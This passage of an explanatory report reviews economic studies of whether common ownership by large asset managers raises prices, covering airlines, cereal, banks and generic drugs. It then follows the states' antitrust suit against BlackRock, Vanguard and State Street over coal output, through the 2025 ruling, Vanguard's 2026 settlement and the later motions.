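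The overlap in ownership was large. At the end of 2016, American Airlines' seven largest shareholders, who together controlled 49.55% of its stock, were all among Southwest's ten largest. The MHHI delta, the part of the concentration index meant to capture common ownership, averaged about 1,400 points across routes in 2001 and about 2,500 in 2014. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, officials presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market would probably increase market power.

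Azar and colleagues then estimated the equation

log(fare) = β × MHHI delta + γ × HHI + controls + route-and-airline effect + quarter effect + error

With the route-and-airline effect, the analysis compares United's fares between Denver and Boston, for example, only with United's fares on that route at other times. The quarter effect removes changes common to all fares. The controls include the number of airlines flying nonstop, the presence of Southwest, and the population and income of the cities at each end.

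Fares rose with common ownership. In the simplest version of the model, they were about 4% higher with an MHHI delta of 2,000 than with one of zero. Across versions, the estimated increase for an average route was 3 to 7%, which is large for an industry whose net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose. This counts against the possibility that investors had simply bought into airlines where they expected demand to grow, because passenger numbers should then have risen along with fares.

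In another check, Azar and colleagues recalculated the index as if only shareholders outside each airline's top ten had any control, and the association with fares disappeared. When they gave all control of each airline to one shareholder, chosen by rank, the effect was clear only for the largest and second-largest shareholders. That is roughly what one would expect if influence over managers matters.

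### BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors

Investors choose what to buy, so fares might affect common ownership instead of the other way around. Azar and colleagues therefore looked for a change in ownership that had nothing to do with airlines. They used a deal announced in June 2009, in which BlackRock would buy Barclays Global Investors, the fund business of the British bank Barclays, for $13.5 billion. Barclays needed to strengthen its finances after the financial crisis, and airline shares were a small part of what it sold.

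The deal affected some airlines much more than others. In early 2009 Barclays was AirTran's fifth-largest shareholder and BlackRock its 17th, and combined they would have been the second-largest. At American, Barclays had a large stake and BlackRock had none, so the deal left the ownership structure unchanged. Because different airlines fly different routes, the deal raised common ownership more on some routes than on others.

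Azar and colleagues calculated how much each route's MHHI delta would have risen if the two firms had already been combined in early 2009. The average increase was 91 points and the largest was 281. They then compared fares on the third of routes with the largest increases and the third with the smallest. Before the announcement, the difference in fares between these groups showed no clear trend. Afterwards, fares rose on the most affected routes relative to the least affected. From this variation, they estimated that common ownership as a whole made tickets 10 to 12% more expensive, and that the deal itself added about half a percent.

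The figure of half a percent, or about a dollar on the average fare of $219, is more reliable than the 10 to 12% because it estimates the effect of a real transaction. The 10 to 12% is extrapolated from an average change of 91 points to a level of about 2,000, more than twenty times as much, and it holds only if every point of common ownership has the same effect.

The timing also raises doubts. The estimates were statistically significant for early 2012 and early 2014, but not for early 2010, 2011 or 2013. Over the same period, United merged with Continental, Southwest bought AirTran and American went bankrupt. Azar and colleagues controlled for each route's exposure to these events, but no such control is perfect.

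### Why market shares confuse the comparison

O'Brien and Waehrer pointed out a more basic problem with the main regression. MHHI delta depends on market shares, which can change along with prices even when ownership does not.

The two-company example from the previous section shows how this happens. This time the companies' costs change, while the demand curve (P = 100 − Q) and ownership stay the same, so each manager always gives the competitor's profit a weight of 0.5.

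| First company's cost | Second company's cost | Price | HHI | MHHI delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 48.57 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 20 | 51.43 | 5,848 | 2,076 |
| 20 | 20 | 54.29 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

When the second company's cost rises, the price goes up and MHHI delta goes down. When the first company's cost rises too, the price and MHHI delta both go up. Although no shares have changed hands, a researcher who had only the last two rows might conclude that common ownership was raising prices, and one who had only the first two might conclude that it was lowering them. Controlling for the HHI does not reliably solve this problem, because the HHI is also calculated from market shares.

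Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, note that economists have known about this problem for more than forty years, from earlier attempts to explain prices by concentration. Using the BlackRock deal solves only part of the problem, because it provides an outside source of variation in who owned the airlines, but the calculation of how much the deal affected each route still uses the airlines' market shares on that route.

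### The dispute over the airline results

One early reply came in July 2017 from O'Brien and three other economists at the consultancy Bates White (Pauline Kennedy, Minjae Song and Keith Waehrer). The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, financed their work, though they state that it had no input. They rebuilt the airline data and found fares 3.7% higher, close to the 4% that Azar and colleagues had found.

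Kennedy and her co-authors then took market shares out of the measure and used the average profit weight among the airlines on each route. A plain regression still linked common ownership to higher fares. But when they used only the differences in ownership that came from the BlackRock deal and from airlines' inclusion in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, common ownership appeared to lower fares. They did not conclude that it does, because a single average per route leaves out differences in how each pair of airlines interacts.

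For a fuller test, they built a structural model. They estimated how passengers choose between airlines, then calculated the fares airlines would set under different assumptions about their managers. They multiplied every profit weight by a single number, τ. If τ is zero, managers ignore their competitors' profits, and if it is one, they behave as the theory predicts when control is proportional to votes. The data were consistent with a τ of zero but not with a τ of one.

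That is evidence against the full effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. In 2019, Park and Seo also estimated a structural model of the airline industry, and they did find higher prices. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of model.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) tested which component of MHHI delta accounted for its correlation with fares. They calculated the measure once with the airlines' real market shares and placebo ownership data, and once with real ownership data and placebo market shares. Only the first version was still correlated with fares. Since the correlation persisted without real ownership data, common ownership is probably not causing it.

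Dennis and colleagues also questioned how the original study treated bankruptcy. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters, and the data lack investors' holdings for those periods. Azar and colleagues had filled the gaps with the last known stakes, which assumes that shareholders kept full control and their full claim on profits, though in practice much of both passes to creditors. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that shareholders lost one or the other, the correlation became much weaker. The correlation also lost statistical significance when they assumed that investors exert control through means open to every shareholder, such as threatening to sell, rather than through the votes they report to the SEC. They found that investors report those votes inconsistently.

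Azar, Schmalz and Tecu defended their original study the same year in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects..."* (2022), which showed that the test with placebo market shares had a flaw. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one of them leaves. Dennis and colleagues set the departed airline's share to zero but left the other at 50%, so the supposedly fixed shares added up to only half the market. Their measure fell even though nobody had bought or sold airline stock.

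Azar and colleagues replaced the original measure with one built only from changes in profit weights between airlines that were on the route in two successive quarters. The new measure was almost uncorrelated with market shares and positively associated with fares. The new estimates imply fares roughly 5 to 7% higher at an MHHI delta of 2,000, compared with 3 to 4% in the equivalent original regressions.

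Azar and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on this point, since airlines enter and leave routes all the time. But the correction deals only with market shares. They accept that investors' choice of airlines could still bias the estimates, and they stress that they never presented the main regression as proof of causation.

They also agree that the effect shrinks if shareholders lose their rights in bankruptcy. But they object that Dennis and colleagues assigned those rights to nobody, when creditors would have held them. In their original study, they found similar results after leaving out quarters in which a major airline was bankrupt. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone have since published a further response.

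In the airline data, fares rise with common ownership among airlines but fall with common ownership between airlines and companies in other industries. The predicted overall effect is higher fares on some routes and lower fares on others, as one would expect if diversified investors want to keep travel costs down for the other companies they own.

### Breakfast cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, chose a market they could study without regressing prices on a concentration index. Four companies sell about 85% of American breakfast cereal, and their ownership differs in ways useful to the study. A charitable foundation with few other holdings owned more than 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017, so Kellogg's should have had more reason than its rivals to compete hard. Post belonged to two larger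 food companies in turn before becoming independent.

The three economists used supermarket scanner data from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how readily shoppers switch between cereals. From this they calculated the markup each manufacturer would charge if it maximised only its own profit, and the markup it would charge if it also gave competitors' profits the weights that common ownership implies. Subtracting each markup from the actual price gives two estimates of what the cereal cost to make.

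They could then check which set of costs was believable. The cost of making corn flakes should depend on the price of corn. The number of similar cereals the shop sells and how rich its customers are may well affect the markup, but they should not affect that cost. If the estimated costs vary with something unrelated to production, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

The assumption that each company maximises its own profit fitted the data better. The test rejected the hypothesis that managers acted on 30% or more of the incentives from common ownership. Below that level, the predicted markups were too similar to tell apart, so a smaller effect remains possible. Thirty percent of a profit weight of 0.7 is about 0.2, which would raise the price in the two-company example from 40 to nearly 44.

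The pricing of individual companies supported the same conclusion. Kellogg's had relatively high profit margins despite its undiversified owner, while Quaker Oats, whose parent company PepsiCo has very diversified shareholders, had low ones. For comparison, Backus and colleagues also ran the older kind of regression on cereal and found that prices were 3 to 4% lower for each 1,000-point increase in the modified index, whereas the airline study had implied fares 2 to 3% higher. They take this as evidence that such regressions are unreliable where companies sell different products and compete on price, not that common ownership makes cereal cheaper.

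Theirs is the most careful test of prices in a single industry, but it covers one product, sold mainly through supermarkets that set the final price. They describe it as "not the final word".

### The long rise in profit weights

In *Common Ownership in America* (2021), the same economists calculated profit weights for S&P 500 companies from 1980 to 2017. If the theory is right, the average weight a company would put on a dollar of another's profit rose over that period from just over $0.20 to almost $0.70. Two companies can also weight each other's profits differently. By these estimates, Kellogg's would put a weight of 0.22 on General Mills' profits, while General Mills would put 0.60 on Kellogg's.

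These numbers are calculated from shareholdings and an assumption about control, not from anything managers did. According to a summary of the research by NYU Stern, the business school where Conlon teaches, much of the increase came before BlackRock and Vanguard grew so large. The general spread of diversification explains more of the increase than concentration among asset managers does, so breaking up the largest managers would undo less of it than the public debate suggests. The weights also tend to be higher where small private investors own more of a company, partly because of the quirk in the formula described in the previous section.

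If weights of this size did govern companies' decisions, the economic loss would be very large. Ederer and Pellegrino's *A Tale of Two Networks* models competition and ownership across the American economy. A draft of the paper put the loss from common ownership in 2021 at between 3.5 and 13.2% of the total benefit to buyers and companies, depending on how shareholders control managers. This estimate isn't evidence that the weights govern companies' decisions, because the model assumes that they do.

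### Banks and generic drugs

Azar, Sahil Raina and Schmalz applied a similar method to American banks and found higher account fees where common ownership was greater. They used the full modified HHI, which combines ordinary concentration with common ownership, so the problem with market shares is at least as serious as in the airline study. They looked for outside sources of variation, but O'Brien and his co-authors object that these sources also depend on market shares.

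Other bank research has found much less evidence of an effect. Jacob Gramlich and Serafin Grundl related prices directly to profit weights, without market shares, and the effect changed sign depending on the details of the calculation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effect of Common Ownership on Profits* (2018) describes a study that addressed this sensitivity by reporting a wide range of plausible estimates instead of a single preferred one. Most of the estimates were small, and they centred roughly on zero. A few were statistically significant in each direction, so the conclusion could depend on which estimate a researcher chose to publish.

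The drug industry offers a clearer decision to study, because a generic manufacturer either enters the market or stays out when a branded medicine loses its legal protection. Entry usually costs the brand owner a great deal of money, so an investor in both companies may prefer that the generic stay out. Newham and colleagues, and separately Gerakos and Xie, measured common ownership between each brand owner and its potential generic competitors, and found less generic entry where common ownership was higher.

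This avoids some of the problems with market shares, because the researchers can measure the overlap in ownership between two particular companies. It also concerns a single large decision that shareholders can easily observe. But investors still choose which drug companies to own. A fund that specialises in health care might hold both the brand owner and the generic companies least suited to making that drug, for reasons unrelated to discouraging entry.

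### Comparisons across many industries

Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021) measured common ownership for whole industries rather than individual markets. They found little robust evidence that it affects how companies behave, according to the literature review in *Active Mutual Fund Common Owners* (2025). Industry-level measures have the advantage of not depending on each company's market share, and covering many industries reduces the risk of generalizing from an unusual one.

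That breadth reduces precision. Schmalz (2021) objects that two prominent studies that found no harm defined industries far more broadly than real markets, and so treated companies as competitors when they were not. Someone flying from Denver to Boston gains nothing from competition between airlines in Florida. If researchers mix true competitors with companies that don't compete, they may miss an effect that exists.

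The same concern applies to the broadest recent study, which covers 52 American industries from 2000 to 2023 that together account for about 63 to 75% of private-sector output. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation announced the results in June 2025 in *New Committee Study Finds No Relationship Between Common Ownership and Prices* (2025). It found no statistically significant positive relationship between common ownership and prices in any of the industries, or in all of them together.

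The committee, a research and advocacy body whose 42 members come partly from the finance industry, says the findings "strongly refute" the claim that common ownership raises prices. That goes too far, because a result that is not statistically significant may be too imprecise to detect a modest effect, and industry-wide prices average over many local markets. Even so, if common ownership were raising prices by 10% across much of the economy, the effect should probably appear in at least a few of the 52 industries.

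### Tests that use mergers between investors

He and Huang (2017) studied many industries, using a series of mergers between financial institutions much as Azar and colleagues had used the BlackRock deal. They found that companies with more common ownership gained market share faster and formed more joint ventures and alliances with competitors. Lewellen and Lowry (2021) doubted that the mergers could support these conclusions.

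Suppose BlackRock holds shares in two companies in an industry and Barclays holds shares in two of their competitors. If the two investors merge, one investor holds shares in all four, so common ownership rises. Researchers have often compared companies affected in this way with companies in industries where only one of the merging investors held shares. Lewellen and Lowry found that the affected companies tended to be faster-growing ones, which recovered better from the 2008–09 financial crisis. Researchers who used this comparison therefore attributed part of an ordinary recovery to common ownership.

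Studying more mergers does not solve this problem by itself. Lewellen and Lowry listed 64 mergers from 1980 to 2015, but the largest took place around the crisis, so most of the affected companies still come from those years. They recommended comparing companies within the same industry, matching them by size and growth, or leaving out the crisis mergers. They also noted that joint ventures and mergers involve fewer than 0.1% of all possible pairs of companies, too few to explain any general weakening of competition.

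They had similar doubts about studies that use changes in the Russell indices. When a company moves between those indices, individual funds trade its shares, but the total held by each asset manager hardly changes. The same problem may weaken the reply by Kennedy and her co-authors, which used membership of the Russell 1000 as one of its two sources of variation.

By late 2023, according to Gerardi and colleagues, only two published papers had followed the recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that common ownership reduced the profits company insiders made by trading their own shares, which suggests better oversight. Kini and colleagues linked common ownership to more competition, more product development and higher investment. Neither paper supports the common-ownership objection, but two papers are limited evidence, and insider trading has little to do with prices.

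### Executive pay

Studies of prices do not show how an investor's wishes would reach a manager. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do so through managers' pay. In their model, common owners accept pay that depends less on performance, so managers make less effort to cut costs, and the higher costs raise prices.

One study of executive pay looked at companies already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index. Index funds then had to buy the competitor's shares, which increased common ownership without changing the existing members' own index status. Their executives' pay became less sensitive to performance, as the model predicts. However, the comparison companies came from other industries, which leaves the study open to the criticism that Lewellen and Lowry made of the merger tests.

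The measure of pay is also open to question. Antón and colleagues used the change in an executive's total wealth when the company does well. The legal scholar David Walker argued in 2019 that the directors who set pay have little influence over this measure in the short run. They have much more control over whether bonuses depend on beating competitors. Such bonuses have become more common, although an owner who wanted less competition would want fewer of them.

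### Where the dispute stands

Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the newest studies with the most credible methods contain relatively little evidence of harm to competition. They are parties to the dispute, since Gerardi and Schenone wrote one of the replies on airlines and Lowry co-wrote the criticism of merger tests. Most of the studies they list found statistically significant effects of common ownership, some of them beneficial. They argue that many of those studies used unreliable comparisons. That criticism seems broadly right for the merger tests and for regressions of prices on MHHI delta, but less so for the research on generic drugs, where the companies and the decision are easier to identify.

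Some researchers see stronger evidence of investor influence among private companies backed by venture capital. Venture investors often sit on boards, own large stakes and invest in few companies, so their relationship with a company is very different from an index fund's relationship with an airline. Several studies have found that companies with the same venture investor share information in ways that affect their alliances and innovation. This sharing can help the companies or restrict competition between them.

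Tian (2026) still calls the evidence mixed in *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks*, a Berkeley dissertation on which other companies firms internally regard as competitors. *Active Mutual Fund Common Owners* studies investors rather than prices. It examines whether active funds that choose to own competitors earn more by doing so, and how they vote on policies that might soften competition.

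Almost all of this research is about the United States. *Common Ownership Around the World* (2026), a set of conference slides, says "we know next to nothing" about other countries. The American results may not apply where companies have a dominant shareholder. For instance, China National Petroleum owns about 83% of PetroChina, so the small stakes of BlackRock and Vanguard seem unlikely to affect the company's output.

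### From an average effect to a court case

The highest airline estimate links higher fares to greater common ownership of the airlines, counting all the larger shareholders together. A court that accepted it would still not know how much of the difference in fares came from BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, or whether any of them had influenced a particular fare.

An expert witness could recalculate the profit weights without the three managers' holdings, but would have to assume who owned those shares instead. If thousands of small investors owned them, the standard formula could give the remaining common owners more influence. The result would also depend on what the witness assumed about control.

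Output cuts are also hard to attribute to investors, because producers make them for many reasons. A coal company may close a mine because natural gas has become cheaper, a power station has shut down or the best seams have run out. To show that investors caused the closure, a plaintiff would need evidence of what they asked for, what the company had planned before they asked, and what similar producers outside their portfolios did at the same time. Most of the studies measure only what investors own, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a letter, a meeting or a vote, and even less about whether several investors made an agreement.

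Averages could be more useful under Section 7, where a court has to judge a risk. Solid evidence from a similar industry could help show that harm is likely, particularly if the plaintiff wants a court to stop future conduct. To get damages, the plaintiff would have to estimate what buyers in the affected market would otherwise have paid, and an estimate from airlines cannot be used for that. Averages are also of limited use to defendants, because an average effect of zero across 52 industries is compatible with a successful campaign to cut output in one of them.

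## The coal lawsuit: what the states allege and where the case stands

On November 27, 2024, eleven Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. They were Texas, Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia and Wyoming. Louisiana and Oklahoma joined in an amended complaint on January 16, 2025. The states accuse the three managers of using their shares in coal companies to hold down production, and of agreeing to do so. The states say this made coal and electricity more expensive. The original complaint, which appears in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), opens by claiming that coal producers had spent four years following "the commands of Larry Fink" and other asset managers instead of market prices.

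The suit concerns nine listed companies that mine coal: Peabody Energy, Arch Resources, CONSOL Energy, NACCO Industries, Hallador Energy, Alpha Metallurgical Resources, Warrior Met Coal, Vistra Energy and Black Hills Corporation. Alpha and Warrior mostly sell coal for making steel, while Vistra and Black Hills are power companies that own mines. Arch and CONSOL have since merged into Core Natural Resources.

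According to the amended complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas summarized it, the three managers together owned between 24.94% and 34.19% of seven of these companies, and 10.85% and 8.30% of the other two. BlackRock was the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine. Vanguard was the largest or second-largest in seven, and State Street was among the top five in seven.

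### The two climate initiatives

Much of the states' evidence of a common plan comes from the climate initiatives the managers joined. Members of Climate Action 100+ pledged to press large emitters to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, while NZAM signatories aimed to bring all the assets they managed to net zero emissions by 2050.

These commitments were about emissions, but accompanying documents dealt with coal directly. A 2023 Climate Action 100+ guide on mining companies stated that reaching net zero means that "coal production declines towards zero". The organisations behind NZAM expected signatories to immediately stop "all financial or other support" to coal companies that were expanding.

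The managers replied that they had not taken part in the mining guide, and that they had publicly reserved the right to act independently, according to their duties and their clients' preferences. All three still held shares in all nine coal companies when the states sued, even if NZAM's organisers had expected signatories to sell all their coal holdings.

The managers joined and left at different times. The dates below come from the court's ruling, Banking Dive, and Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock, Vanguard Accused of Antitrust Violations by Texas*.

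| Manager | Climate Action 100+ | NZAM |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Joined in January 2020; moved its membership to a single unit in 2024 | Joined in 2021; still a member when the states sued |
| State Street | Joined in November 2020; left in February 2024 | Joined in 2021, a few weeks after the other two; still a member when the states sued |
| Vanguard | Never joined | Joined in 2021, on the same day as BlackRock; left in 2022 |

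NZAM's members once included 18 of the 20 largest American asset managers. In February 2026 it relaunched without its 2050 commitment and without any of the biggest American firms, according to *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The states knew about the earlier departures when they sued, but argued that the managers' shareholdings threatened competition whether or not they still belonged to the groups.

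### What the managers allegedly did

The states also have to connect the pledges to the coal companies. They allege that BlackRock voted against or withheld votes from several coal company directors because of inadequate climate disclosures or targets. State Street opposed directors of companies whose reporting fell short of the framework drawn up by the international Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Vanguard met with the management of at least four of the companies between 2021 and 2023.

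In their motion to dismiss the case, the managers argued that the states had no example of them ever telling a coal company to cut output, according to Fidelity's *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. PYMNTS reports that they also argued that BlackRock and State Street had not voted in unison, that shareholders had re-elected the directors those two opposed, and that Vanguard had never voted against a coal company's leadership.

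Vanguard came closest to such an instruction in a 2021 paper on what it expected of companies with large coal businesses. It wrote that there was a scientific consensus that meeting the Paris targets "will require that companies reduce thermal coal production" (thermal coal is the kind burned in power stations). The states have less evidence about Vanguard's private meetings. They note that foreign coal companies had told Vanguard in earlier meetings that they expected to reduce their exposure to thermal coal, and infer that Vanguard wanted the same from American companies. That is fairly weak evidence of what Vanguard said to Peabody or Arch.

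The states' main answer is that nobody needed to mention output, because a coal company has no realistic way to cut its emissions except by mining less. This argument is stronger for coal than for most products. A carmaker can sell cleaner cars, but most of the emissions from coal come from burning it, and a mining company can do little about those, so asking it to lower emissions per ton is nearly the same as asking it to mine fewer tons.

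The states also object to the disclosures that investors sought. Climate Action 100+ wanted mining companies to publish their planned thermal coal production and the emissions that would come from burning the coal they sold. Vanguard wanted coal producers to explain how thermal coal would remain relevant over the next 10, 20 and 30 years. The states argue that if every producer publishes such figures, each can work out how much its competitors intend to mine and hold back its own output with less fear of losing customers to them.

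### Prices and output from 2019 to 2022

The states allege harm in the market for thermal coal as a whole and in the market for coal from the South Powder River Basin, a region of large surface mines in Wyoming.

| Change from 2019 to 2022, as alleged | Thermal coal | South Powder River Basin coal |
|---|---|---|
| Average market price | +25.5% | +21.2% |
| Output of the listed coal companies in that market | −19.2% | −18.2% |
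| Output of privately held producers | no figure in the ruling | +6.1% |

The managers object to starting the comparison in 2019. Coal output fell sharply in 2020, partly because pandemic lockdowns reduced demand for electricity. According to S&P Global (2025), American mines produced 706.0 million short tons in 2019, 535.6 million in 2020, 577.7 million in 2021 and 594.8 million in 2022. Output in 2022 was therefore about 16% lower than in 2019 but about 11% higher than in 2020.

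Neither 2019 nor 2020 is a good baseline. 2020 was a pandemic year, and starting in 2019 assumes that an industry in decline for over a decade would otherwise have stopped shrinking. An economist would have to estimate how much coal the companies would have mined in 2022 without pressure from the managers, given the number of coal power stations still open and the price of competing fuels.

The companies' decline also looks less unusual when compared with the national figures. Their thermal coal output fell by 19.2%, only a few percentage points more than all American coal output. If they mined half of the country's coal in 2019, other producers' output fell by about 12%. This estimate is rough because the national figures include coal for steelmaking and the one-half share is an assumption.

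BlackRock told the court in September 2025 that production had fallen because demand from coal power stations had been falling for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, a running list of news reports on the case. Falling demand explains the lower output, but on its own it should also have lowered the price, which rose. General inflation probably accounts for some of the increase, since American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same years, but the managers still need to explain why the companies did not mine more when coal became more valuable.

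S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) attributes the limits on coal production to economic and logistical forces unrelated to shareholders. A mine that has laid off its workers cannot expand in a few months, and extra coal is no use to a power station if the railway can't deliver it. Owners may also hesitate to invest in a mine when many of its customers plan to close.

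That makes the comparison with private producers the states' best economic evidence. Private mines in the South Powder River Basin sold similar coal in the same market and presumably faced similar problems with railways and workers, yet their output rose. But the comparison covers only one of the two markets. It may also include so few mines that one reopening or change of owner could affect the result. A good test would compare mines with similar costs and coal quality, and check whether the listed companies limited output more after the managers voted against their directors or met their executives.

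### The ruling of August 2025

The managers asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2025. On May 22 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly filed a statement of interest, which allowed them to argue about the law without becoming parties to the case. They backed the states' reading of Section 7 and took part in the hearing on June 9. Two finance industry groups, the Investment Company Institute and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, supported the managers.

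At the hearing, according to Law360, Judge Jeremy Kernodle wondered whether pressing coal companies for more detailed climate disclosures was enough for the suit to proceed. On August 1 he decided that it was enough when combined with the other allegations.

| Counts | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I | Section 7: acquiring and using shares to reduce competition | Continues |
| II | Section 1: agreeing to press for lower coal output | Continues |
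| III | Section 1: agreeing to press for disclosure of output plans | Continues |
| IV–XIV | Related claims under the antitrust laws of nine states | Continue |
| XV–XVII | Consumer protection claims against BlackRock under Texas, Montana and Iowa law | Continue |
| XVIII–XX | Consumer protection claims under Louisiana law and one Nebraska statute | Dismissed |
| XXI | Claim against BlackRock under another Nebraska statute | Continues |

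The consumer protection claims mainly concern four BlackRock funds. The states say BlackRock marketed these funds as not following an ESG (environmental, social and governance) strategy, but used their coal shares to pursue ESG goals.

The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* wrongly lists the state antitrust claims as dismissed, but the judge expressly refused to dismiss Counts IV to XIV. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* correctly reports that the judge dismissed only some of the consumer protection claims.

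The ruling is a limited victory for the states, because at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they describe a plausible violation. Kernodle found that the states had no direct evidence of an agreement among the managers, and he called it "a close call" whether the indirect evidence was sufficient. He left the dispute over the baseline year and the question of what caused the fall in output for later. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the decision a "major victory", while BlackRock said the case rested on "an absurd theory", according to Berman Tabacco's *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action to Proceed*.

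The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. The states filed a second amended complaint on January 5, 2026.

### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard settled on February 25, 2026, and left the case the next day. It denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $29.5 million. In return, the thirteen states gave up all their existing climate-related antitrust and consumer protection claims against it, including any unrelated to coal. The settlement's restrictions on Vanguard's conduct matter more than the payment, which is roughly $4 for every $1 million of American shares it manages.

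Those restrictions, set out in the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), last for five years. They apply to investments in American listed companies by the American funds that Vanguard runs itself, and they cover every industry. During that time Vanguard may not:

- try to direct a company's strategy or operations, or urge it to take any particular step to cut carbon emissions;
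- nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their votes;
- sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting a company to do something;
- belong to an organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets, or that requires its members to make climate commitments.

The agreement names NZAM, Climate Action 100+ and Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, as examples of such organisations. Vanguard also had to leave PRI, a much broader network for responsible investment.

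Vanguard must begin every meeting with a company by explaining that its funds do not intend to influence the company's strategy, and that nothing it raises is a condition of its support for a director. It cannot discuss how it plans to vote. It can still vote against directors and talk to companies about how their boards work and whether they report the material risks that the SEC requires them to disclose. But it must do so to protect long-term value "at the particular company in question", which appears to rule out acting as a universal owner.

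Some of the deal's terms govern who casts the votes. By the end of June 2027, Vanguard must make reasonable efforts to offer a choice of voting policies to investors in funds that together hold at least half of the American shares covered by the deal. It must keep offering a choice until at least the end of June 2032, and one option must be to vote as each company's management recommends. During the five years of restrictions, Vanguard's stewardship staff may not coordinate votes or company meetings with the outside firms that manage some Vanguard-branded funds.

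Another part of the deal could hurt BlackRock and State Street. Vanguard agreed to give the states documents from up to eight people, including all reasonably available communications with the climate groups from 2020 to 2024, and to make up to three current or former employees or executives available for questioning. If the three managers made a private agreement, these records are one of the likelier places to find evidence of it, so finding none would make the states' indirect evidence look weaker.

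Accounts differ on how much Vanguard gave up. The Missouri Attorney General's Office announced "the strongest passivity commitments in the industry", but according to *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the commitments largely reflect what asset managers already did. The NYU Stern center thinks both are right, because most of the industry had already retreated. BlackRock, for example, supported more than 40% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2021 and less than 2% in 2025. Managers that retreated voluntarily can change their minds when politics or their clients' wishes change, but Vanguard cannot do so before February 2031.

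The states' settlement with Vanguard limits its conduct but does not require it to sell any coal shares. Vanguard may keep its existing stakes in all nine companies, so the settlement does not address the objection to common ownership itself. The original complaint had asked the court to consider forced sales if necessary, and S&P Global reports that some conservative politicians and organisations criticised the case because it might damage the coal companies' finances. Selling a quarter or a third of a small company's shares could depress their price.

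### BlackRock, State Street and the price of electricity

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. After the settlement, Paxton accused them of taking part in "anticompetitive schemes that hurt American energy", ESG Dive reports. The NYU Stern center suggests they may want to protect their right to press companies on issues like climate reporting and board diversity. BlackRock opposed 124 directors in 2025 because their companies lagged on climate reporting, and it might have to give up some of this activity if it accepted terms like Vanguard's. The center also thinks the two would win on appeal even if they lost at trial, perhaps by arguing that the First Amendment protects their ESG investing and engagement. No court has ruled on that argument in this case.

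On March 16, 2026, BlackRock and State Street asked the judge to narrow the case before trial. Vickers (2026), in *Vanguard, State Street look to trim US states' antitrust claims with judgment*, mistakenly names Vanguard instead of BlackRock, but describes the target as the federal claims on behalf of people who bought electricity or coal. The dispute is over how far down the supply chain buyers can recover damages. Suppose shareholder pressure made a coal company charge more. The power station that bought the coal might pass some of the cost on to a utility, which might pass some of that on to households, often at rates that a state regulator has to approve. Since 1977, federal law has generally allowed only the direct buyer to recover damages for an overcharge, partly because it is hard to work out how much of it each buyer bore.

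The states responded on April 13 that the Supreme Court precedent the managers relied on did not bar their claims. The managers replied that the states were now defending "almost none of the damages named in their complaint", according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). The managers said the states were still pressing claims for electricity consumers in Nebraska and Iowa. If the managers win the motion, the states could recover much less money, but the ruling would not end their requests for court orders or their claims under state law.

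The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. In September 2026 the Climate Litigation Database listed the states' April response as the latest filing, but it omitted the managers' May reply, so it may be out of date. Neither the database nor Law360 lists a trial date or a settlement with BlackRock or State Street.

### If Texas drops out

The biggest change since then came in November 2026, when Texans elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to succeed Paxton as attorney general. *Texas AG Ken Paxton drops several high-profile lawsuits* (Koski, 2026) reported on November 24 that Paxton had begun abandoning cases. A local report, *Paxton Drops CAIR Terror Designation Suit, Trans Care Cases* (Focal News, 2026), lists suits involving a Muslim civil rights group, doctors who provided gender-transition care, the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue and college sports, but not the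 coal case. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels et al., 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and may not continue some of the more controversial ones. As of early December, Texas appears to still be in the coal case, but whether the state will stay in after Johnson takes office is uncertain.

Johnson might face little resistance from Texas Republicans if he dropped the lawsuit. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how BlackRock got itself removed from a state blacklist of firms accused of boycotting fossil fuels and has been investing in data centers and the gas plants that power them. In May 2026, Fink appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades. BlackRock says it has about $500 billion invested in listed Texas companies.

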